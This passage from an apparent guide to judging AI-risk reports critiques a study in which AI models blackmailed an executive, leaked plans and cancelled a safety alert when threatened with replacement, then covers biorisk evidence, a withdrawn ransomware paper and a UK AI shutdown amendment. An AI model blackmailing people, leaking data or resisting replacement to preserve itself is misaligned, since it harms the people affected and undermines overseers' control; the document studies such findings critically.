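| Blackmailing Kyle (five models from five companies) | 96%, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79%, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Leaking the plans | 99–100%, several models including GPT-4.1 | 4%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Cancelling the alert | 94%, DeepSeek-R1 | 0%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

Those percentages measure what models wrote in repeated runs of a few simulated stories. No real person received a threat, and Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in actual use. Another thousand runs would make the 96 per cent figure more precise but would not show what the model would do in a different scenario.

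The researchers also chose stories that would produce bad behaviour. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that they closed off the alternatives. If a model tried to email the chief executive, they added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch wanted a demonstration that was "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. Lynch also said the models always had the option of accepting replacement.

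Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised this style of work a month later. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

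Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of scheming research. Many claims depend on anecdotes, many studies lack a hypothesis or a control group, the theory behind them is unclear, and researchers describe the results in terms that assume human intentions. They suggest testing whether the results depend on the frightening story. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. This creates a similar conflict between instructions, but nobody would consider inconsistent recommendations a threat to humanity.

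The blackmail study does better on some of these points than on others. It reported rates and included a control in which nothing threatened the models with replacement. No model blackmailed anyone in the control, and Salib reports that only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, in one of a hundred runs. Unlike an earlier experiment, the study didn't tell models that "nothing else matters" apart from their goal, and some chose blackmail even with no assigned goal. So the threat of replacement changed the models' behaviour, which wasn't random error or simple obedience to an order.

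The control can't show why the threat had that effect. A model might act to preserve itself, or it might continue a familiar plot in which a threatened machine turns on its owner. In May 2026 Anthropic favoured something close to the second explanation. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes the company's researchers blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. The cause makes no difference to Kyle, but it matters for prediction, because a model that follows a plot may behave well in situations that don't resemble one.

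Sören Mindermann, one of the study's authors, says the broad criticism applies more selectively than a quick reading suggests, and Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that not all of their objections apply to every paper. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, argues that the company put the artificial conditions "front-and-centre" and shouldn't take all the blame for misleading headlines. That defence applies better to the paper than to McGregor's answer in the clip, whose audience had never seen the conditions.

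It is also unclear whether the models knew they were being tested. They misbehaved less in runs where they suspected the scenario was fake, so the rates could understate how often they would misbehave if they believed it was real. The rates could also overstate misbehavior in real use, since few real offices leave an AI with a choice between blackmail and replacement. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against reporting a single rate from such tests, because some errors can be seen only by reading the full records.

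Salib accepts that the results don't necessarily mean that 96 per cent of real AI email managers would try to blackmail their bosses, but then writes that similar situations "arise frequently" in the real world, because companies often replace old models. The test combined replacement with a secret affair and no other way to object, and that combination is uncommon. Salib's recommendation that the law should start treating AI systems as actors with duties of their own therefore needs other evidence.

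A campaigner could truthfully tell a lawmaker that most leading models tested in mid-2025 chose blackmail in a simulation designed to leave them few other options. That claim still justifies concern about giving AI systems access to private email, and the campaigner could defend it under hostile questioning.

### A chain of citations: AI and biological weapons

Some claims look well supported because a report lists many sources for them, but those sources all lead back to one. A well-known example concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In September 2023, GovAI's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release this way, for example because they could help people develop biological weapons.

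That November a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, checked every citation on biological risk in the GovAI paper and reported in *Propaganda or Science* that none provided good evidence. The best were statements by Anthropic about tests whose data nobody outside the company could see. Most of the rest led back to one classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and gave some advice on obtaining them.

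The exercise had no control group, such as a similar class using only a search engine, so nobody could tell whether the chatbots had added anything. A reader following the procedure would have noticed this at the third step, but only after finding the original exercise in the second. 1a3orn also noted that nearly all the weak papers had the same funder, Open Philanthropy.

The audit itself misdescribed the GovAI paper, which proposed holding back particular models if their risks outweighed the benefits, as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. The audit's main finding was about the evidence available in 2023, and it doesn't support people who quote it today as proof that AI can't help with biological weapons.

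In January 2024 the RAND Corporation published a better experiment, which compared teams that planned a fictional biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a chatbot. It found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their plans. Models had improved considerably by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

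An AI model's test score doesn't establish how much it would help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models (roughly four people) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet (roughly five people). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

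The 2023 claim was therefore poorly supported at the time, but part of it later became much more credible. Models acquired expert-level knowledge, but the evidence that mid-2025 models help beginners with laboratory work was still weak. The later tests mainly used closed models, so a report that applies their results to open-weight models also has to show that open models have caught up.

### A report that disappeared

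*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the cybersecurity company Safe Security, drew on about 2,800 incidents to claim that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont ridiculed it that autumn, pointing out that it listed almost every major ransomware group as a user of AI without giving evidence. MIT then took the paper down.

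The first two steps would have exposed the problem. The 80 per cent was presented as a measurement, so a reader should ask how the researchers decided that an attack involved AI. The paper attributed the attacks to groups that it said used AI, but such a group may not use AI in every attack. Anyone who looked for the evidence about a single group would have found little to show even that the group used AI. The fifth step would have given readers a reason to look harder, because Safe Security sells products that help companies manage this kind of risk.

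The AI Futures Project also made mistakes, but it left its old forecasts available and explained what had changed. That is much more useful to someone who has already quoted the report, whereas an official who cited the ransomware figure in a speech has a broken link and no corrected number.

### Reassuring claims

Reports that play down the risks need the same checks. President Trump's adviser David Sacks cited *Lessons from a Chimp* as showing that scheming tests rely on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". But Summerfield and colleagues, who wrote the paper, say they don't aim to dismiss the possibility of scheming and want better methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously. They also found good practice in some of the papers they reviewed. Their criticism weakens the evidence that current models scheme, but doesn't show that the models are free of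 scheming.

An experiment that finds no significant effect can also mislead. The results of the trial with 153 beginners are consistent with AI more than doubling the chance of success on a typical task, but also with AI reducing it. A lobbyist who calls the trial proof that AI doesn't help with biology overstates the result as much as a campaigner who cites the virology test as proof that anyone can now make a virus.

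Good news from companies also needs checking. Anthropic says that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on its blackmail test. It achieved this partly by training models on stories in which fictional AIs face similar pressure and explain why they behave well. The models may have learned a general lesson or only how to recognise this kind of story. The same firm designed the test, trained the models and reported the score. The result would be more convincing if it came from an outside evaluator using situations very different from the test's office scenario.

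## Tracing a report into policy

An organisation that wants to know whether its report affected policy can search policy documents for citations, compare the report's wording with that of laws and speeches, or reconstruct how an idea reached the people who adopted it. Counting citations is the easiest method. Reconstruction takes far more work but gives the strongest evidence.

### Citations in policy documents

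Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from the websites of governments, international organisations and think tanks. Its software matches the references in each document to the studies they cite, so an author can look up a paper and see who has cited it. Altmetric offers a similar service that also covers news stories.

A policy citation shows that whoever wrote the document knew of the study and chose to list it. It doesn't show that they read past the abstract, that a minister saw it, or that the policy would have been different without it. The citation may be purely symbolic, or officials may have cited the study to reject it. Citation databases also miss a lot of influence. They don't record private briefings, and bills don't list references, so a campaigner who drafts a clause of a new law may get no citations for it.

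Having no policy citations is normal. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) combined Overton's records with Scopus, an index of academic publications, to study 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Bank, cited between 2015 and 2023. These organisations cited only 0.71 per cent of the papers published since 2015. Most of the cited papers were first cited one to two years after publication, so a report that nobody has cited after six months hasn't necessarily failed. A study based on Scopus would also miss a report like *AI 2027*, however many officials cited it, because it was published on its own website.

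A few scientists receive a large share of policy citations. Asatani and colleagues split the credit for each cited paper equally among its authors, then counted how many authors it took to account for 30 per cent of the cited papers in each field. It took 0.62 per cent of policy-cited scientists in climate modelling (258 people) and 3.5 per cent in data science and AI. Newcomers may therefore find it easier to get cited on AI than on climate, though the data science and AI category covers much more than AI policy and the data end in 2023.

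Past policy citations were a strong predictor of new ones. A paper had a more than 10 per cent chance of being cited if any of its authors already had eight or more policy-cited papers. To test whether these scientists chose more useful subjects, Asatani and colleagues paired 2,450 climate papers by the 258 leading scientists with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited 50.1 per cent of the leading scientists' papers and 28.1 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that close relationships with international bodies may explain the gap.

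That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The researchers picked the leading scientists because policy documents cited them often, so their papers were bound to be cited often. Two papers on the same topic can also differ in quality. And 97 of the 258 scientists had helped to write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which count as policy documents, so some of them may have been citing themselves.

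### Indirect citations

Research often reaches a government through a document someone else wrote. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 policy documents about AI and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. They sorted the links into four pathways, based on whether the research influences a policy document directly or indirectly and whether anything reinforces that influence. Reinforcement might occur, for example, if a ministry cites both a paper and an international report that relies on it.

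Indirect influence was important, and it passed mainly through intergovernmental organisations. Research from EU countries mostly served the EU and those organisations, while American research supported policymaking in the United States and abroad. An author therefore needs to search more than one government's documents. If the OECD cites a paper on AI incidents and a ministry then cites the OECD, the ministry's document may not mention the paper at all. Asatani and colleagues found that the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization tend to cite new research before smaller bodies do, so their documents are a sensible place to start.

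Long citation chains are weak evidence of influence, though. Asatani's team also looked at papers that policy documents cite only through other papers, and found that 93.3 per cent of all papers had some connection to policy. In information science, 71.2 per cent were within three steps of a policy document. Almost any researcher could therefore claim "indirect influence". An organisation's claim means more if it can name the intermediate document and show which of its findings reached policy that way.

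### Searching for words

When an official borrows an idea without citing anyone, the wording may still reveal its source. The simplest test is to count how many documents contain a particular term. Segerie's search of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI matched only exact wording, so the choice of term mattered a great deal. The table compares its counts with a reader's recount based on meaning and Segerie's own check of the most relevant submissions. All figures come from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* and the discussion below it.

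| What was counted | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| "Red lines" | More than 200 | At least 13% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.07% |
| Any concern about losing control of AI (judged by an AI model) | 108 | 7% |
| Extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | About 9 | 0.6% |

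A search for the word "takeover" would have missed 107 of the 108 submissions that the AI model found. One of them, from the Portuguese research organisation DTx, warned of AI reaching "a superintelligent level", a phrase that a search for "superintelligence" would miss. Another, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, described AI agents "resisting correction".

The 108 could be too high, however. They include a submission in which South Korea's AI Safety Institute warned that regulation might come too late once AI passes certain tipping points, which isn't clearly a concern about losing control. Segerie replied that many of the quotations the reader had published didn't show a fear of extinction. With an AI model's help, he reread 64 submissions tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals and counted about nine that expressed that fear.

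So the answer is 1, 9, 15 or 108, depending on the question. A person could check the AI model's work by reading 50 submissions that it flagged and 50 that it didn't. If just 2 per cent of the 1,426 unflagged submissions should have been flagged, the true total would be about 137 rather than 108.

A word count also needs a comparison to show influence. CeSIA campaigned for red lines on AI, and more than 200 submissions called for them. The campaign may have prompted some of these calls, but diplomats used the phrase long before anyone applied it to AI, and some submissions could have come from organisations that had signed the call for red lines. CeSIA could leave out the signatories, run the same search on a consultation from before the campaign, and check whether the remaining authors wanted the same red lines. A distinctive definition or an unusual number is better evidence of influence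 than a common phrase.

Submissions also show only what people asked governments or the UN to do. *Lost in Translation*, by Aaronson and Moreno, compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI and whether the comments shaped what followed. Less than 1 per cent of the population took part in each country, which is unsurprising, since 1 per cent of Americans would be more than three million people. Officials in all three countries showed little responsiveness, which is a bigger problem for tracing influence. If a government doesn't explain which comments it accepted and why, an organisation whose proposal appears in the final policy can't tell whether officials took it from its submission, someone else's or their own earlier draft. The paper recommends that governments respond publicly to the comments they receive.

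### Process tracing

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events. The researcher breaks a causal story into links, works out what evidence each link should have left, and looks for it. They then do the same for rival explanations.

Suppose a think tank proposes that companies report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, and a bill with a 72-hour deadline appears a year later. The think tank can claim credit only if its report came out before officials settled on the deadline. If a draft older than the report already has the deadline, the claim is wrong. If there is no such draft, the claim could be true, but that alone doesn't prove much. Political scientists call this a "hoop test", because an explanation has to get through the hoop to stay in contention.

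The matching number isn't strong evidence either, because EU data protection law has used a 72-hour deadline since 2018 and officials could have copied it from there. The evidence would be much stronger if the bill repeated an odd definition, or even a mistake, that appears only in the think tank's report. Such evidence is called a "smoking gun" because it is hard to explain any other way. The lack of a smoking gun doesn't refute the story, since officials often rewrite what they borrow.

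The probabilities of the links multiply, as with the steps from publication to action. If four links are independent and each is 80 per cent likely, the whole story is only 41 per cent likely (0.8⁴). It therefore helps to mark each link as documented or inferred, and to spend most of the effort on the weakest.

### J.D. Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025, a few weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President Vance gave an interview to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo. Vance said he was worried about AI and had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might carry on if the United States paused.

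People who work on AI safety disagreed about how to interpret this. Some thought the scenario had failed, because Vance saw a pause mainly as a way to lose a race with China. Others thought it was a remarkable achievement for one piece of writing to get a vice president to consider a pause at all. They pointed out that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so he could hardly have got that idea from *AI 2027*. A sceptic replied that policymakers who have to choose between a pause and beating China will always choose beating China.

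The interview is weak evidence for either side. Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance's willingness to discuss it doesn't show that he got the idea from the scenario. He could have taken his answer from the scenario's race between American and Chinese companies, but he could also have given it without reading the scenario. The best comparison is with his speech at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He sounded more worried in the May interview, but a speech to foreign governments and a long conversation with a columnist call for different tones, and other briefings and events in the three months between them could also explain the change.

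No pause followed. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, has "Winning the Race" in its title. The administration took more interest in AI's dangers a year later. In June 2026 it restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security, and in July Axios reported that it had only just come around to the idea of AI safety.

Anthropic's Mythos is a better explanation for this than a delayed effect of *AI 2027*. Mythos had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Segerie, who wants more advocacy and has no reason to play down its effects, concedes that Mythos and Anthropic's meeting with the White House may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than every civil society group combined. He adds that the executive order that followed didn't deal with biological weapons or loss of control. If *AI 2027* had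 been the main cause, the new policies would probably have addressed its central warning, that AI systems will escape human control. They dealt mostly with hacking, which Mythos had demonstrated.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Vance read *AI 2027* | Documented, by his own account |
| He was publicly worried about AI in May 2025 | Documented |
| Reading it made him more worried | Inferred |
| He raised its concerns inside the administration | Inferred |
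| The United States paused AI development | Did not happen |
| It contributed to the security measures of 2026 | Inferred, with a stronger rival explanation |

Interviews with Vance's staff could settle the third and fourth links. The case would be much stronger if an aide recalled him asking officials about the scenario, or if a memo with its main points had circulated. Without such evidence, the AI Futures Project can say that it reached Vance, but not that it changed what he did.

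### ControlAI and amendment NC12

ControlAI's case is easier to trace because Parliament keeps records. The campaign began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, and by May 2026 it had 125 supporters across the country's legislatures. One of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) with a cross-party group on 18 March 2026 as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

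NC12 would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency that posed a "catastrophic risk". Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have challenged some enforcement measures in the High Court. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

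The claim that ControlAI helped draft the amendment comes from lgonza and a co-author, who assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. They belong to a group that ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft, which they disclose. Computer Weekly confirms that ControlAI backed the amendment but not that it helped write it.

The wording supports their account. ControlAI's statement for parliamentarians says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". NC12 would have required reports every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". It also mentions "superintelligent AI" by name, which is unlikely to be a coincidence in a bill about network security. This is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that ControlAI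 influenced the text. It is weaker evidence that ControlAI's briefings convinced Sobel, who may have been worried about AI before he met anyone from the campaign.

NC12 was also much milder than what ControlAI wants. It would have created an emergency off switch without limiting the development of superintelligence, and it doesn't contain the word "extinction". ControlAI may have seen this as a first step, or Sobel may have thought that nothing stronger had a chance of passing.

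Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), the official record, shows that Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, argued for NC12 when the Commons debated the bill on 16 June. She warned that superintelligent systems could act outside human control. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government direct companies when a threat to their systems endangered national security. He said this could include telling a company to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel asked Narayan for a meeting, and he agreed.

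The Commons never voted on NC12. It rejected the three amendments it did vote on, by 255 to 77, 258 to 151 and 246 to 162. About half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, so even if all those MPs had backed NC12, it would have lost heavily without help from other parties. A meeting with the minister was probably more useful to Sobel than a defeat. The bill went to the House of Lords the next day without the clause.

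The debate did get Narayan to put on record that ministers could use the bill against a dangerous AI model. British courts can sometimes consult a minister's statements when a law is ambiguous. But that power depends on a company being able to isolate the model quickly, which NC12's requirements for equipment and practice were meant to ensure.

### After the Commons debate

Pressure on the government grew over the summer. In July, parliamentarians complained that the UK cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A few days later, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) described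 peers calling for emergency powers such as an AI kill switch.

The government then proposed its own changes. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a 19 October amendment meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, probably describes the same amendment. Smith reads it as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

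ControlAI's supporters could argue that NC12 led to this clause. The timing fits, since Sobel tabled NC12 seven months earlier and its backers had been promised a meeting with the minister responsible. But several other explanations fit too. Mythos had shown what AI could do to computer security. In June the United States cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which reminded British ministers how much they depended on American companies. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Any of these could have led officials to act without NC12.

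The content doesn't point clearly to NC12 either. The October clause was about inspection, testing and learning from incidents, whereas NC12 was mainly about shutting systems down. Amendment 6, also from the June debate, looks closer to the part about learning from incidents. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), it would have sent technical information about incidents involving AI to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Officials could have borrowed from either amendment, or from neither.

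The phrase "kill switch" is also a poor guide to whether the idea behind NC12 spread. Journalists used it for NC12 and peers used it in September, but in the June debate several MPs used it for Chinese-made components that could let a manufacturer disable buses or machinery from abroad. A count of the phrase in Hansard would include speeches about London's buses that were unrelated to NC12.

The government also appears to have resisted ControlAI's main demand. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A month later the government chose inspections and tests.

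| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| ControlAI briefed parliamentarians and gained public supporters | Documented |
| A briefing convinced Sobel | Inferred |
| ControlAI helped to draft NC12 | Reported by people close to ControlAI, and supported by the wording |
| MPs debated NC12 and the minister answered it | Documented |
| NC12 became part of the bill in the Commons | Did not happen |
| NC12 led to the government's October clause | Inferred, with several rival explanations |

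The best evidence on the last link would probably be a record of Sobel's meeting with Narayan. NC12 would deserve much of the credit if officials left that meeting with instructions to draft new powers over AI, and less if their earliest draft predates it, though the June debate could still have sped up their work. ControlAI had no recorded meetings with ministers in the technology department up to the end of 2025, according to lgonza, while AI companies and their allies had 314. Any influence ControlAI had on the department in that period therefore probably went through parliamentarians or the prime minister's office, which it had briefed.

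Even complete records might not show how much credit ControlAI deserves. Suppose Sobel would never have tabled the amendment without ControlAI's help, and ControlAI could never have tabled it without an MP. Both would then have been necessary, so each could claim full credit. Funders who add up such claims will count the same amendment more than once. They would learn more by asking each organisation what would have happened without it, and then asking someone with no stake in the answer, such as a parliamentary clerk or an official who worked on the bill.

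## Testing whether a report changed anyone's mind

Policy documents are poor evidence of what people think, because officials can borrow a report's wording without believing its argument. A sound test of whether a report changed minds measures people's beliefs before and after they see it, includes a comparison group that doesn't see it, and ends with a choice that requires people to give something up.

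Without measuring opinions beforehand, an organisation can mistake people who already agreed with it for people it persuaded. If 60 per cent of the staff at a briefing say afterwards that people could lose control of AI, perhaps 60 per cent already thought so before it began.

The test needs a comparison group because opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose 40 per cent of a report's readers were worried about AI in June and 55 per cent were in August. If the share rose from 40 to 50 per cent over the same period among similar people who never saw the report, the report accounts for five of the 15 points. The researcher should decide at random who gets the report, because people who choose to read about AI risk differ from people who don't.

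Legislators may tick a box saying that AI is a serious problem just to be polite. Using one of their few parliamentary questions to ask about it is stronger evidence that they mean it, because they give up the chance to ask about something else.

A lawmaker's thanks after a briefing are weak evidence that it convinced them if nearly everyone offers them. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of lawmakers leave a briefing convinced, and that 95 per cent of the convinced and 90 per cent of the unconvinced thank the presenters. A lawmaker's thanks then raise the chance that they are convinced from 30 to 31 per cent. If 60 per cent of the convinced would sign a public statement, but only 10 per cent of the others would, a signature raises that chance from 30 to 72 per cent.

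### Experiments with mayors and officials

The best experiments with officials come from development economics. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two of them with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities.

In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers told them the location and sample size of a real study, then offered them its result in exchange for tickets to a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their guess about a third of the way towards it, and further if the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their guess at all.

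That experiment measured beliefs only minutes later. In the other, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session at a 2016 convention. A local presenter described trials in which reminder letters made more people pay their taxes, and handed out a policy brief. Just under 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, giving up time they could have spent networking. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned officials in the mayors' towns without knowing which group each town was in.

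In the control group, 32 per cent of towns sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Averaged over everyone invited, most of whom stayed away, the gain was roughly 4 points, or one extra town sending reminders for every 26 invitations. Given the margin of error, the effect of attending could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

Attending also moved officials' beliefs closer to the presenter's main estimate, which was that the letters increase payment by 12 per cent. Estimates in the control group were off by about 7 percentage points on average, and attendance cut that error by a fifth. Both mayors' and tax officials' estimates improved, although the researchers had invited only the mayors.

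Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that recommending the policy without the evidence would have worked as well. They also chose a cheap, uncontroversial policy that brings in money, and presented it with an organisation the mayors trusted. Reports on AI risk usually recommend costly, disputed measures whose benefit is preventing a disaster. Even for an easy policy, the way officials hear about it may matter. In the Spanish trial of advice about Wikipedia pages, emails never raised adoption by more than 1.7 points, perhaps because an email is easier to ignore than a presenter.

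In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked more closely at how people weigh evidence. About a fifth of their 400 participants were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated the probabilities of different possible effects of a school programme, saw hypothetical results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and then estimated the probabilities again.

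Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies, a typical participant would be overconfident and expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while a careful reasoner would expect 4.1. Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing the programmes less well.

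If officials treat a warning about AI as bad news, a report on AI risk may start at a disadvantage. But Hjort and colleagues found little sign of a bias against bad news in Brazil, and in Vivalt and Coville's data the bias is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Participants gave cash transfers 36 per cent on average. Seeing larger estimates of the transfers' effect raised that share by 7.1 percentage points, while seeing wider margins of error cut it by 8.4. People mostly ignored uncertainty when stating their beliefs but seem to have taken it into account when allocating money, which is a good reason to measure both beliefs and spending.

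Participants also responded better to sample sizes than to the equivalent margins of error, which fits with the Brazilian officials' willingness to pay more for large studies. An author who wants officials to notice how strong a finding is should therefore state the number of people or test runs behind it.

Written briefs have a weaker record. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) tested a brief on farming programmes. Researchers randomly assigned readers to different versions of the brief or to a control group, and asked for their opinions before and after. The brief helped some readers form an opinion, but *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), by the same team, found no evidence that it changed beliefs people already held.

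According to the Institute of Development Studies' *Exploring the impact of research communications*, the study team emailed more than 75,000 people and only 807, about 1 per cent, took part. Those who did were probably more interested in research than the rest. If the brief couldn't shift their existing beliefs, it probably wouldn't have done better with people who ignored the email.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on beliefs | Effect on decisions |
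|---|---|---|---|
| Children's programmes, Brazil | 764 officials | Moved about a third of the way to the evidence within minutes | Not measured for policy |
| Reminder letters, Brazil | 1,818 towns | Error a fifth smaller after 15–24 months | 10 points more adoption among those who attended |
| School programmes | 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers | Moved, and more on good news | Shares of real money shifted by 7–8 points |
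| Farming brief | 807 readers | Some formed opinions, but no sign that existing beliefs changed | Self-reports only |

These results may mean that information has the most effect on people without a firm view. Few mayors probably had strong opinions about reminder letters. If so, this would be good news for AI campaigners, since most of the British parliamentarians ControlAI met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

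### Arguments about AI risk

Firm opinions about AI risk are much harder to shift. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 specialists in relevant fields who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests. The two groups exchanged arguments and evidence for weeks.

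The two groups stayed far apart. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics gave a 0.12 per cent chance. A later journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes it as exploring "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

If weeks of discussion with well-informed opponents barely change a sceptic's mind, a 60-page report is unlikely to do so. But the institute chose these forecasters because they disagreed so strongly, and the reactions of people who have already settled on a number are a poor basis for predicting those of an aide who has never thought about the question. The exercise also took place before most of the evidence that campaigners now use, including the blackmail tests and the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the sceptics may have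 changed their minds since.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the project, said on the podcast featured in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. For those sceptics, the dispute is partly about timing, so evidence that powerful AI is arriving quickly might persuade them more than another argument that it would be dangerous.

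Short conversations with the public have small effects too. Segerie, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of public opinion to the 53rd. Segerie concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear a message many times from different people.

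He may be too pessimistic about first meetings. Canvassers usually raise contentious subjects on which people already have opinions, while Segerie himself says that many officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. The farming brief suggests that a first encounter can help form a view even when later ones do little to change it. But a view formed in half an hour may not last, and nobody has checked whether officials still hold it six months later.

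Segerie knows of almost no systematic research on which messages about AI risk work, except a 2025 report from a group called Seismic. He takes from it that people may first worry about how AI affects things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health, and only later about catastrophe. He would like to know what moves a cabinet adviser from worrying about cyberattacks to worrying about loss of control. Schiff and Schiff's experiment with state legislators can't be used to find this out, because it measured clicks and attendance.

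### ControlAI's conversion rates

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI's advisers invite lawmakers to sign a public statement. About one in three of the lawmakers they had met by May 2025 did so. By May 2026, the share of people briefed who then sign had reached about 48.5 per cent, according to lgonza and a co-author.

The later rate leaves out politicians who already supported the campaign and those who signed by email or before their meeting started. These exclusions make sense because a briefing can't convert someone who has already signed. But García Martínez described the earlier figure simply as a share of the lawmakers ControlAI had met, so a change in counting may explain some of the rise.

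The totals are also hard to reconcile. lgonza reports 125 supporters and more than 160 meetings. If 160 meetings each involved one uncommitted lawmaker, a 48.5 per cent rate would produce about 78 signatures and leave 47 unexplained. Emails from the public brought in an estimated five to ten signatures. Other lawmakers may have signed without a meeting, or several may have attended the same one, but lgonza doesn't give a breakdown.

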